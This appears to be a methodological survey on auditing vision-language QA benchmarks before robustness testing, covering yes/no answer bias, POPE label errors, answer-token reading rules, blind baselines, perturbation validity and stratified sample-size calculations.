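VQA-CP and GQA-OOD each use a single definition of a rare answer. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built nine test sets to find out whether one definition could represent the others. A model might guess the answer from the question's opening words, a keyword such as "grass", or an object in the picture. Three of the sets each cover one of these clues, and the other six cover pairs of keywords, pairs of objects, and four combinations of different clues.

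To choose a keyword, the team measured how much more often a word and an answer occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that, among 10,000 items, 200 questions contain "grass" and 500 have the answer "green". The two would occur together in 10 items by chance. If they occur together in 80, the measure is log 8. The word with the highest value becomes the item's keyword. The team then grouped items by clue and identified the rare answers using the same thresholds as GQA-OOD.

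BUTD scored 65.2% on the ordinary test items. On the rare-answer sets, its score ranged from 32.4% when items were grouped by the question's opening words to 56.9% when they were grouped by opening words, keyword and object combined. The apparent drop from rare answers was therefore between 8.3 and 32.8 points, depending on how the items were grouped. Adding Learned-Mixin+H raised BUTD's VQA-CP score from 41.57% to 52.01% but lowered its mean over the nine rare-answer sets from 46.80% to 45.85%. Its score rose by less than one point on each of three sets and fell by up to 3.2 points on the other six. Improvement on VQA-CP was thus a poor predictor of improvement on the rare-answer sets. However, the nine sets are not independent tests, because 79% of the items in the opening-words set also appear in the single-object set.

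### When a perturbation pushes a model towards "yes"

These studies varied how common each answer was. A robustness evaluation usually keeps the correct answers the same, but the perturbation changes how likely the model is to give each answer. The effect on accuracy depends on how many test items have each correct answer.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions whose answer is "yes" and 90% of those whose answer is "no". A misleading caption makes it more inclined to say "yes", so its accuracy rises to 96% on the "yes" questions and falls to 70% on the "no" questions.

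| Share of yes-items | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with caption | Drop (points) | "Yes" replies, clean | "Yes" replies with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 14.8 | 26.0% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 83.0% | 7.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% |
| 80% | 90.0% | 90.8% | −0.8 | 74.0% | 82.8% |

The drop is 20 − 26*y* points, where *y* is the share of yes-items. It reaches zero at about 77% yes-items, and above that the caption seems to help. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it is 90% for every mix.

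In every row, accuracy rises by 6 points on yes-items and falls by 20 points on no-items, which shows that the model has shifted towards answering "yes". The overall share of "yes" replies also rises each time, but by 17.2, 13.0 or 8.8 points depending on the mix of items, so it cannot replace the two separate accuracies.

Even when a test set has equal numbers of yes-items and no-items, accuracy needs to be reported separately for each. If accuracy rose from 85% to 95% on yes-items and fell from 85% to 75% on no-items, overall accuracy would stay at 85% even though many of the model's answers had changed.

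The separate accuracies also help distinguish a lean towards "yes" from a weaker ability to tell yes-items from no-items. In signal detection theory, a model answers "yes" when a noisy measure of the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the noise follows the same normal distribution for both kinds of item, lowering the threshold enough to raise accuracy on yes-items from 90% to 96% would reduce accuracy on no-items from 90% to about 79%. In the invented case, it fell to 70%. Under these assumptions, the lean explains about half of the loss on no-items, and a weaker ability to tell the items apart explains the rest.

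### POPE and the choice of absent objects

POPE, the yes/no benchmark for object presence, balances its answers by design. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the most common version, which uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, an image dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has three questions about objects listed in its labels and three about objects that are not.

POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways. The random version draws them from all the objects that are not in the photograph. The popular version takes the absent objects that are most frequent in the dataset. The adversarial version takes those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a photograph of a kitchen. Each version has 1,500 yes-items and 1,500 no-items. The yes-items are identical in all three, so any difference in a model's results across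 versions comes from the no-items.

The table shows accuracy for two of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, computed from their counts with the original labels.

| Items | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-items, same in all versions | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| No-items, random | 96.0% | 99.3% |
| No-items, popular | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| No-items, adversarial | 75.9% | 95.7% |
| All items, random | 94.7% | 89.5% |
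| All items, adversarial | 84.7% | 87.7% |

InternVL2.5-26B leads by 5 points on the random version and trails by 3 on the adversarial one, even though both versions have equal numbers of yes-items and no-items. It answers "yes" more readily, which adds few errors when the absent object is unlikely to appear in the scene but many when the object would fit. InternVL2.5-26B would also lead on the adversarial version if yes-items made up more than 59% of it.

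The yes and no answers are balanced only if the labels are right. Two people checked every item in the 500 photographs and agreed on a new label, marking unclear cases as ambiguous. Among the yes-items, 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the no-items. Typical mistakes on yes-items were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli, while on no-items the original labellers had often missed something small, such as a person in the background.

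Wrong labels on yes-items reward a model for saying "yes" to an object that is not there. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and ranked the models again by F1, POPE's main measure. F1 combines the share of yes-items a model finds with the share of its "yes" replies that are right. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while PaliGemma2-3B rose from 14th to fourth. On the random version of POPE, the number of objects that InternVL2.5-26B wrongly reported rose from 60 to 111. Only 1.3 points separated first from tenth in the original ranking, so modest changes were enough to reorder it.

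The correction also changed the balance of answers. Yes-items now make up about 43% of the total, averaged over the three versions, and Neuhaus and Hein warn that this imbalance may bias accuracy. It does not explain InternVL2.5-26B's fall in the ranking, because the model still ranks tenth when yes and no accuracy get equal weight for every model. Its accuracy on the corrected items is 99.0% for yes and 86.1% for no.

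### Reading "yes" or "no" from the output

The way an evaluator turns a model's output into "yes" or "no" can produce the same pattern as a perturbation. A model generates each piece of its reply by scoring every entry in its vocabulary. Instead of reading the reply, some evaluation code compares the scores of one "yes" entry and one "no" entry. But the vocabulary has several entries for each word, with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

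For *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, an audit published in October 2026, Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE items. Every reply began with the capitalised form of "yes" or "no" that has a preceding space, so a rule that compares the two lower-case forms without a space was comparing tokens that never began a reply. They compared this two-token rule with an eight-token rule that matches the model's actual reply. These are the results of both rules on the same 3,000 adversarial items.

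| | Eight-entry rule | Two-entry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right on yes-items | 1,174 (78.3%) | 1,438 (95.9%) |
| Right on no-items | 1,318 (87.9%) | 658 (43.9%) |
| Share read as "yes" | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, all items | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| F1 | 82.2% | 76.1% |

The two-entry rule counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" replies as "yes". This halved accuracy on no-items and raised it on yes-items. A reader who saw only the second column would conclude that the model was strongly biased towards "yes", even though its replies had not changed. The gain on yes-items partly offsets the loss on no-items, so the difference in overall accuracy again depends on the share of yes-items. It is 13.2 points when answers are balanced and zero when about 71% of the items are yes-items.

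F1 fell by 6.1 points on the adversarial version, 5.4 on the popular one and 3.2 on the random one. Misreading the replies in this way would therefore make the adversarial questions seem even harder than they are. The same error could create a drop between clean and perturbed runs. Jayakumar and Thilak note that the end of the prompt affects which form of the word comes first, so changing the prompt could make a fixed rule fail even if the model gave the same answer.

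The audit also covered four other models. The eight vocabulary entries that worked for LLaVA-1.5-7B gave an F1 of zero on two models with different vocabularies. Searching the generated text for the first "yes" or "no" worked on three of the models but failed on InstructBLIP, where its F1 was 66.7%, the same as answering "yes" to every question. Looking up the right entries in each model's vocabulary gave F1 scores between 80% and 92% for every model.

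The evidence is weaker on how far this affects published work. The main run used one model, compressed to 4-bit precision. Jayakumar and Thilak also surveyed six papers that reported improvements on POPE, none of which stated its rule for reading the answers. Five reported adversarial gains smaller than 6.1 points, but the papers don't show whether those gains come from the reading rule. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend recording the first piece of every reply and publishing the results item by item, which takes little effort.

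### Drops on different kinds of question

Yes/no, number and open-ended questions can lose very different amounts of accuracy under the same change to the image, and a pooled figure hides this. For example, *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed et al., 2024) tested six models on 3,000 VQA v2 images and 16,000 questions, using 14 corruptions at five severities. Averaged over models and severities, accuracy fell by 21.0 points under shot noise, which adds grain to the picture, 19.6 under zoom blur and 5.4 under changes in brightness.

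The main results pool all question types, so different combinations of losses across the types could produce the same overall drop. If 39% of the questions were yes/no, the 19.6-point drop under zoom blur could be a loss of 19.6 points on every type, or 10 points on yes/no questions and about 26 on the rest.

*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores. The researchers tested InstructBLIP on 1,600 VQA v2 questions about 32 photographs, before and after an adversarial change to the images. The overall score fell from 78.0% to 42.4%. The table lists the separate scores and adds two other ways of expressing each loss.

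| Questions | Clean | Changed | Drop (points) | Share of clean score lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 94.3% | 71.1% | 23.2 | 25% | 81% |
| Number | 69.7% | 50.6% | 19.1 | 27% | 41% |
| Other | 67.0% | 17.6% | 49.4 | 74% | 84% |

The last column requires an estimate of how accurate guessing would be. The estimates here come from Teney and colleagues, who drew random answers at the frequencies found in VQA v2's training set and scored 65.55% on yes/no questions, 22.55% on number questions and 7.95% on the others. On yes/no questions, the model began 28.7 points above guessing and lost 23.2 of those points.

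"Other" questions suffer most on every measure, but the order of yes/no and number questions depends on the measure. Yes/no questions lose more points than number questions but a slightly smaller share of their clean score. As a share of their lead over guessing, they lose twice as much as number questions and almost as much as "other" questions. This result also depends on how accurate the guesser is assumed to be. Against a coin toss, yes/no questions would have lost 52% of their lead instead of 81%. Their remaining score of 71% doesn't show that they are more robust, because guessing alone would achieve most of it.

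The published totals imply that about 39% of the sample was yes/no questions, 12% number questions and 49% other questions. Weighting the three types equally, similar to the mean-per-type accuracy used with the TDIUC benchmark, would give a drop of 30.6 points instead of the pooled 35.6.

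## Auditing a test set before using it

Researchers can find most of these distortions before they perturb any images. They need the models' replies to the unchanged items and a spreadsheet with one row per item, giving its source, question type, answer format and correct answer. The five steps below run roughly from least to most work, starting with counting rows and ending with a step that requires people to look at altered images.

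### Step 1: Tabulate source against question type and answer format

An audit should record the number of items in every combination of source and question type, and the answer format of each source. The table gives this information for five sources, using the item counts and capability labels in *DatBench*. MME-RealWorld is a collection of high-resolution real-world images.

| Source | Answer format | Diagrams and tables | Spatial relations | Text in scenes | Counting |
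|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld | multiple choice | 5,933 | 7,698 | 6,240 | – |
| AI2D | multiple choice | 3,088 | – | – | – |
| RealWorldQA | multiple choice | – | 764 | – | – |
| TextVQA | open-ended | – | – | 5,000 | – |
| TallyQA | open-ended | – | – | – | 38,589 |

The empty cells show which comparisons are impossible. All the counting items come from TallyQA, and TallyQA supplies no other type of item. If blur lowers the score on these items by 20 points, we can't tell whether the cause is the counting task or TallyQA's images. Suppose the drop in each cell is the sum of a source effect *a* and a question-type effect *b*. We can estimate only *a* + *b* from the TallyQA cell, however many items it holds.

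MME-RealWorld covers the other three types in a single format, so the drops on those types can be compared without a change of source or format. Scene text is harder to interpret because it appears in two sources, one multiple choice and the other open-ended. A difference between them could come from the source, the format, or both.

The sum *a* + *b* also assumes that a source has the same effect on every type of question. Checking this requires two sources that both cover the same two types, and no pair in this table does. When a type has only one source, evaluators can either find a second source or limit the claim to that source's questions, such as "TallyQA's counting questions".

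It helps to label items individually instead of by dataset. The DatologyAI team mention that MME-RealWorld and MMBench contain many counting questions about crowded scenes, which dataset-level labels hide. Relabelling these questions would fill some of the empty counting cells.

The label "multiple choice" is too coarse, because a model's score can depend on how the options are formatted. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) presented the same questions in 48 formats, combining four kinds of option label (A, a, 1 or I), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. They ran seven models on five datasets and rotated the options to cancel any preference for a position. On A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge about pictures, LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest to first when the format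 changed, a difference of nearly 50 points.

Part of the cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into vocabulary entries. When a label is written "(A)", some tokenizers merge the opening bracket with the letter, so the model never receives the bare "A" it has to output. In formats where this happened, average accuracy was 43.4% lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 30.6% lower for LLaVA-OV, but 4.2% higher for Phi-4. MMMU-Pro uses this bracketed style. If a model often fails to return the right letter, its accuracy has less room to fall when images are blurred, so punctuation alone could make it look robust to blur.

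The effect is smaller in newer models but has not gone away. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on the high-resolution benchmark V*Bench, depending on the format. The clean items are worth running in two or three formats. If accuracy varies between formats by as much as the drop under study, a comparison between sources with different formats means little.

Removing the answer options changes the results further. Rosenthal and colleagues compared model rankings with and without options using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.67 on V*Bench but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. *DatBench* gives a headline figure of "up to 35%" for the fall in scores when multiple-choice questions become open-ended, slightly less than the 37-point average fall on AI2D.

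Some multiple-choice questions cannot be converted to open-ended ones. "Which of the following…" makes no sense without a list, and LogicVista's puzzles offer pictures as options. The open-ended cell has to stay empty for these questions.

### Step 2: Tabulate the correct answers within each cell

For each cell, researchers can compute the shares of yes and no items among yes/no questions, how often the correct option is in each position for multiple choice, and the share of the most common answer for open-ended questions. The largest share in a cell is the accuracy a model would reach by always giving the same reply. Clean accuracy only a little above that share and a large difference in these shares between cells that the study will compare are both warning signs.

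For example, Lan and colleagues tested seven models on 300 POPE items, 149 of them yes-items, and allowed the models to reply "unknown". When they replaced each photograph with a plain black image, four of the models answered "no" to every question. These four scored 50% because about half the items were no-items. The same answers would have scored 80% on a set with 80% no-items.

Partial damage also pushed models toward answering "no". With three quarters of each picture blacked out, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 95% to 58% on yes-items but only from 99% to 96% on no-items. Its overall accuracy fell 20 points on this balanced set, but would have fallen about 10 points on a set with 20% yes-items and about 30 points on one with 80%.

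Counting questions have a similar weakness. The DatologyAI team found that the answers in CountBench cluster at low numbers, which makes them easier to guess.

### Step 3: Run the blind baseline in each cell

One check is to give the models every question without its image and compare their accuracy in each cell with both the clean accuracy and the rate expected from guessing. The table shows two measures from *DatBench* for four of its capabilities. Grounding means marking where a named object is in the picture. The last column shows the share of items that the team removed because too many of its 27 models answered them correctly without the image.

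| Capability | Visual gain (points) | Removed as solvable blind |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 60.2 | 41.6% |
| Grounding | 42.3 | 27.7% |
| Spatial relations | 14.9 | 19.0% |
| Mathematics | 13.0 | 47.8% |

Spatial and mathematical questions have similarly small visual gains, which the team attribute to guessing from the text. This is plausible for mathematics, where nearly half the items could be solved blind. It is less convincing for spatial questions. Qwen3-VL-8B got only 13.2% of them right with the image, against 44.7% in mathematics, so removing the image could not lower its accuracy much. A small visual gain can mean that the questions are easy without the image or too hard even with it, and reporting clean and blind accuracy separately distinguishes the two cases. In either case, corrupting the image cannot lower accuracy much.

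Deleting every item that some model solves blind (without the image) can remove much of a test set. *DatBench* removed 54% of its pool this way, including 72% of the general questions. That group contains VQA-v2, the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 70%, which counts items that at least one of the 27 models solved blind.

Thresholds for multiple-choice items are hard to set because models can guess correctly. If 27 models guessed at random among four options, an average of 6.75 would be right on each item, and a cut-off of six would discard the roughly 53% of items that more than six models got right by luck. The true figure will differ because real models do not guess independently. Comparing each model's blind accuracy with the guessing rate avoids the problem.

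Deleting items also changes the composition. General questions made up 47% of the *DatBench* pool before this filter and 28% afterwards, while document questions rose from 25% to 33% and became the largest group. A team that filters its test set should therefore repeat the first two steps.

The same test can be run with the question removed instead of the image. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave five models only the picture or video and the answer options. Across six benchmarks the models averaged 51.6%, compared with 61.1% when they also saw the question.

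The wrong options often describe things that are not in the image, so a model can sometimes find the right answer without reading the question. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scored 42.1% just by choosing the option that best matched the image. On MMStar, whose makers had removed questions that models could solve without the image, ViLA-3B scored 40.5% with the question and 39.6% without it.

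A test that rewords the question can hardly lower a model's accuracy much if the question adds only 0.9 points to it. A small drop on such a test therefore doesn't show how well the model handles new phrasing. Clean accuracy minus accuracy without the question is a rough limit on the drop from rewording, just as visual gain is a rough limit on the drop from image corruption.

Zhang, Li and Fernando also report that easy options affect over 80% of questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure includes every question that at least one of the five models answered correctly. If all five guessed at random, at least one would be correct on 67% of five-option questions and 76% of four-option ones. The share of questions that all five models answered correctly is better evidence. It was 13.7% on MMStar and 35.4% on SEED-Bench, compared with well under 1% expected from independent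 guesses.

To make the options harder, the team had a language model write new wrong answers and kept those that CLIP-style matching rated as close to the picture. On NExT-QA, a video benchmark with five options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy without the question fell from 62.3% to 25.6%, near the 20% expected from guessing. Its accuracy with the question also fell, from 79.6% to 50.4%. The team did no systematic human study of the new options' quality, so some of this second drop may be due to "wrong" options that are actually right.

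### Step 4: Check labels and duplicates

One way to audit a test set is to draw about 100 items at random from each cell and have two people answer them from the picture before they see the stored answer. If five of the 100 stored answers are wrong, the true error rate in that cell is probably between 2% and 11%. The sample should include items that the models got right, because a model can agree with a wrong label.

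*DatBench* used a cheaper but less complete method. It flagged the items that all 27 models got wrong, then had GPT-5.2 judge each one with the stored answer in view. GPT-5.2 rejected 0.7% of VQA-v2, 24.3% of MMMU-Pro and 49.8% of the video-monitoring questions in MME-RealWorld.

The headline figure of up to 42% is the rate for all spatial questions combined (3,560 of 8,462). It includes images too coarse to show the answer as well as wrong or ambiguous labels. It may be too high, because the judge was told to reject doubtful cases. It may also miss errors, because a wrong label passed the check if even one model's answer matched it.

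Bad items of this kind make models look more robust than they are, because an item marked wrong both before and after the perturbation adds nothing to the measured drop. If 42% of a test set consists of such items and the model loses 20 points on the rest, the measured drop is 0.58 × 20 = 11.6 points. Blur would then seem almost twice as harmful on a source with clean labels as on this noisy one, even if it did the same damage to both. On yes/no questions, wrong labels can also cause wrong answers to be counted as correct, as RePOPE found. The error rate therefore needs to be similar across the cells that a study compares.

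Matching items by image file and question text finds duplicates, and a further search for near-identical images catches resized copies. Duplicates are common when researchers pool benchmarks. MMStar draws its items from six older datasets, so combining it with one of them may count the same question twice. Pooling the three versions of POPE counts every question whose correct answer is "yes" three times.

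Duplicates give a source extra weight. *DatBench* includes MathVerse's 3,940 items twice, once with reasoning and once without, so they make up 64% of its mathematics group. Counting them once would reduce MathVerse's share to 47%.

### Step 5: Check that the perturbation preserves the correct answer

A perturbation that is fair for one question type can be invalid for another. The table sorts some common cases.

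| Change to the image | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Picture no longer shows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | counting, colour | "Which side?" | – |
| Colour inversion | counting, object presence | "What colour?" | – |
| Grayscale | counting, reading most text | – | "What colour?" |
| Strong blur | colour of large objects | – | reading small text |
| Black box over the named object | questions about other objects | – | presence or colour of that object |

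Auditors can check a test set by showing the altered pictures to people who have not seen the originals and allowing them to answer "cannot tell". They can do this for perhaps 50 items of each question type, then compute how often these answers differ from the stored ones. If a flip changes the correct answer to 15% of the items in a cell, even a perfect model would lose 15 points there. Any rate clearly above the disagreement rate on unaltered pictures is a reason to act.

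If a perturbation changes an item's correct answer and the new answer is known, researchers can score against the new answer. If the new answer is unknown, they should remove the item from both the clean and perturbed runs so that both contain the same questions.

Unanswerable items raise a further problem, because declining to answer is sensible but lowers accuracy. When Lan and colleagues mixed pictures with 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on POPE fell from 96% to 60%. When the models could also answer "unknown", its accuracy fell from 94% to 15%, because it chose "unknown" for 81% of the items. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose "unknown", and its accuracy fell only from 94% to 74%.

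LLaVA-1.5-7B looks much more robust than Qwen3-VL-32B by accuracy alone, but the comparison mostly reflects how often each model guesses instead of replying "unknown". Several models still got about 70% right on these noisy pictures, so the answer was often recoverable and Qwen3-VL-32B probably replied "unknown" too often. Counting those replies separately would show this difference.

Masking causes even sharper disagreement about what counts as robust. Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and covered the named object with a black box. These are the percentages of "yes" replies for four of their seven models.

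| Model | POPE, original | POPE, masked | MME, original | MME, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 74 | 83 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 71 | 74 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 59 | 79 | 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 44 | 80 | 35 |

When a black rectangle covers the object in question, Qwen3-VL-32B loses 22 points on POPE and 55 on MME, a broad benchmark of yes/no questions, if its replies are scored against the original answers. It therefore looks more robust on POPE. But if "no" becomes the right answer because the object is no longer visible, the same replies are right on only 26% of the POPE items and 72% of the MME items, which makes the model look more robust on MME. Researchers have to decide which answer is correct before they run the test. "Cannot tell" may be the fairest choice, since a black rectangle in a kitchen could well be hiding a refrigerator.

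The difference between the two sources also depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma-3-12B lost slightly more "yes" replies on POPE than on MME. Each POPE figure is based on only 117 items, so it has a margin of error of up to about 9 points.

### When a small drop comes from the items

A test set can pass all five checks and still be too easy to reveal a weakness. When Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, the vectors that represent the image in the language model's input, accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

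Guessing from the text cannot explain the models' accuracy after most of the image tokens were deleted, because both models scored 50% without a picture. The visual encoder may have already mixed information from different parts of the image, so the remaining tokens still contained much of the information in the deleted ones. Or a rough impression of the scene may be enough to tell whether it contains a refrigerator. Neither explanation implies that the models could read a receipt from a quarter of its tokens.

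Blacking out 75% of the picture itself did more damage, lowering the seven models' scores on POPE by 14 to 19 points. POPE is also not an easy source under every perturbation. Noise at 75% lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 36 points on POPE but only 11 on MME.

Accuracy also hides damage that has not yet changed an answer. Lan and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right answer on POPE's yes-items as

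margin = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

The model replies "yes" when the margin is above zero. Covering the object reduced the average margin from 4.56 to 1.14, and the average probability of "yes" from 0.93 to 0.61. If a perturbation lowers every margin by 3, an item that started at 5 stays correct, but one that started at 2 becomes wrong. Accuracy would therefore stay the same on a test set made up of items like the first and fall to zero on one made up of items like the second, even though the perturbation weakened the model's preference equally in both.

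The median margin in each cell is worth recording when a model's probabilities are available. If accuracy drops slightly but the margin falls sharply, this suggests that the items were easy enough for the model to lose confidence and still answer correctly. When probabilities are unavailable, evaluators can instead add harder items of the same type or strengthen the perturbation until accuracy begins to fall.

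### Medical questions

Medical test sets need extra checks. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing the robustness of medical visual question answering, has three requirements, the first of which is to measure robustness on differences that occur in real medical data. A model that withstands artificial noise may still fail on images from another kind of scan. The audit should therefore record features such as the type of scan and the part of the body, and treat them as strata.

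The second requirement concerns scoring, because matching words can mark a correct reply wrong. For example, "no fracture" and "the bone is intact" mean much the same but share no words. Word matching could also show a drop in scores when a perturbation changes how a model phrases its replies but not their medical content. The framework therefore uses a language model to compare meanings.

The third is to report simple baselines, including one without the image. Some of these did surprisingly well in the team's experiments, so testing without the image is as necessary for medical scans as for everyday photographs.

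### Testing a feature that nobody recorded

The audit can only sort items by features that someone has recorded. If questions about text happen to come with smaller images and no one has recorded image size, a table of results by question type will make a problem caused by size look like a problem with text.

Auditors can test whether a score depends on irrelevant features of the images by altering those features and computing the score again. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, ICCV 2025) applied this method to four benchmarks that compare how models treat pictures of women and men. The pictures also differ in their objects and backgrounds, so the team altered those and left the people unchanged. Masking just 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed some bias scores greatly, by up to 175% for models that generate text and up to 43% for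 versions of CLIP. The scores must therefore have depended partly on the people's surroundings.

The same design works for a robustness result. Suppose that blur lowers accuracy by 30 points on text questions and by 4 on object-presence questions, and that the images for the text questions are smaller. The researchers could shrink the object-presence images to the same size and repeat both the clean and the blurred runs. If the drop on object presence rises from 4 points to 20, size accounts for much of the gap, but if it stays near 4, size doesn't explain the gap.

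Shrinking an image can itself affect the results, so the clean run has to be repeated with shrunken images too. For masking, a useful control is to cover an irrelevant area of the same size. If that changes the result just as much, the change is due to the masking itself rather than the suspected feature.

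## Drawing a stratified sample

After auditing their pool of candidate items, researchers have to decide how many items of each kind to test. A simple random draw roughly preserves the pool's imbalance, so it can include very few items from small groups. If 3% of the pool are counting questions, a draw of 200 items will contain about six of them. To draw a stratified sample, researchers divide the pool into groups, called strata, and draw a set number of items at random from each.

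### Choosing the strata

The most useful strata are groups in which the perturbation is likely to lower performance by different amounts. Question type, source and answer format are obvious candidates, but analysing data can reveal others. Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, fine-tuned four models on each of 23 tasks separately and tested each resulting model on 29 tasks. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden skills that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

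In tests of how well training on one task carries over to another, reading text in an image turned out to be a different skill from multi-step reasoning, so a single stratum of "hard questions" would mix the two. Expected answer length also had a surprisingly strong influence, so it is worth recording for open-ended items. These results suggest strata to try, but they don't show that blur affects those strata differently.

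Researchers should write down the strata before they see any results. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which proposes a way to pick small subsets of prompts for testing language models, recommends fixing and publishing the selection settings before any model is run, because someone could otherwise adjust them afterwards to favour one model. Choosing strata after seeing the results carries a similar risk. If a perturbation does equal damage in every stratum and a team runs 20 independent tests for unusually vulnerable strata at the 5% level, the team has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of wrongly finding at least one.

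The audit shows which question types come from only one source. In a crossed design, each type comes from several sources, as in this invented example with 1,200 items.

| Question type | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reading text | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With this sample, the team can compare counting items with text items within each source and average the three differences. If the items vary about equally in every combination of source and item type, this average is as precise as a comparison that takes all 600 items of each type from a single source.

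*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studies models that receive a damaged image and a mistyped question together. It draws 1,500 questions equally from GQA, OK-VQA and VQAv2, and balances the question types within each dataset.

### How many items a stratum needs

The number depends on how often the perturbation changes an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Let *b* be the share of items it breaks (right before, wrong after) and *r* the share it repairs (wrong before, right after). A broken item adds 1 to the count of lost answers, a repaired item subtracts 1, and every other item adds 0. For *n* independent items, this gives:

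drop = *b* − *r*

variance per item = *b* + *r* − (*b* − *r*)²

standard error of the drop = √(variance per item / *n*)

If blur breaks 12% of items and repairs 4%, the drop is 8 points and the variance per item is 0.16 − 0.0064 = 0.1536. With 200 items, the standard error is √(0.1536/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 5.4 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anything from 2.6 to 13.4 points. A margin of 3 points needs

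*n* = 1.96² × 0.1536 / 0.03² ≈ 656 items.

These rates are realistic. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities. On average, corruption changed the answer from right to wrong on 12.0% of the items and from wrong to right on 4.8%, although the team had chosen items sensitive to corruption.

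Testing the same items both clean and blurred saves a lot of work. If the team measured clean accuracy (80%) on one random set and blurred accuracy (72%) on another, it would need 1,544 items in each set to get the same margin of error.

The required sample size depends on the shares of items that the perturbation breaks (*b*) and repairs (*r*), not just on the net drop. Measuring an 8-point drop takes 315 items if the perturbation breaks 8% and repairs none, but 1,339 if it breaks 20% and repairs 12%. A small pilot can give rough estimates of *b* and *r*.

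Two strata have independent errors, so the variance of the difference between their drops is the sum of the two drops' variances. If both strata have the same variance and number of items, the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.4, times that of either drop. With 656 items in each stratum, the margin of error on the difference is 4.2 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,312 items per stratum.

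These figures limit how many strata a team can fill. Four question types from three sources make 12 cells, so 656 items per cell would require 7,872 items. If the team needs a 3-point margin only for each question type, it can spread the 656 items over the three sources. That takes about 219 items per cell, or 2,628 in total, but the drop in any single cell then has a margin of about 5 points. If that is still too many items, the team can merge strata that it expects to behave alike, preferably before it runs the models.

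The formula assumes that items are independent, but this assumption fails when several questions share an image. A common correction multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of questions per image and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With six questions per photograph, as in POPE, and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so 656 items become 984. Drawing one question per image avoids the problem. Wan and Wang's 1,500 questions came from 1,065 groups of images, and they calculated the uncertainty in their results by resampling whole groups.

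*GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tested models that locate buttons and other elements in screenshots, probably illustrates what happens without this correction. Changing the visual style altered the outcome of 698 of 4,680 predictions, making 378 worse and 320 better. The net drop is 1.2 points, and the formula above gives a margin of 1.1, which would just exclude zero, but the paper reports that the change was not distinguishable from zero. The predictions came from several models, so many of them presumably concerned the same screenshots and were not independent.

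### Dividing the items among the strata

Suppose the budget allows *n* items in total. Let *H* be the number of strata, *N* the size of the pool, *N*ₕ the number of pool items in stratum *h* and *S*ₕ the standard deviation of the item outcomes there, which is the square root of the variance per item. There are three common ways to set the sample size *n*ₕ for each stratum:

proportional: *n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ / *N*

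equal: *n*ₕ = *n* / *H*

Neyman: *n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / (sum of *N*ₖ*S*ₖ over all strata *k*)

Proportional sampling keeps the pool's mix, equal sampling ignores it, and Neyman allocation takes more items from strata that are large or variable.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 items has the same invented strata as before, 80% object presence and 20% reading text. Blur changes the answers to 5% of the object items from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, so accuracy drops 4 points. For the text items, the figures are 34% and 4%, a drop of 30 points. The standard deviation of the per-item change is 0.24 for object items and 0.54 for text items. The table shows ways to divide a sample of 400 items between the strata, with standard errors in points.

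| Allocation | Object items | Text items | Standard error, pooled drop | Standard error, gap between strata | Plain average of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 320 | 80 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 1.56 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| Neyman | 257 | 143 | 1.51 | 4.7 | 13.3 |

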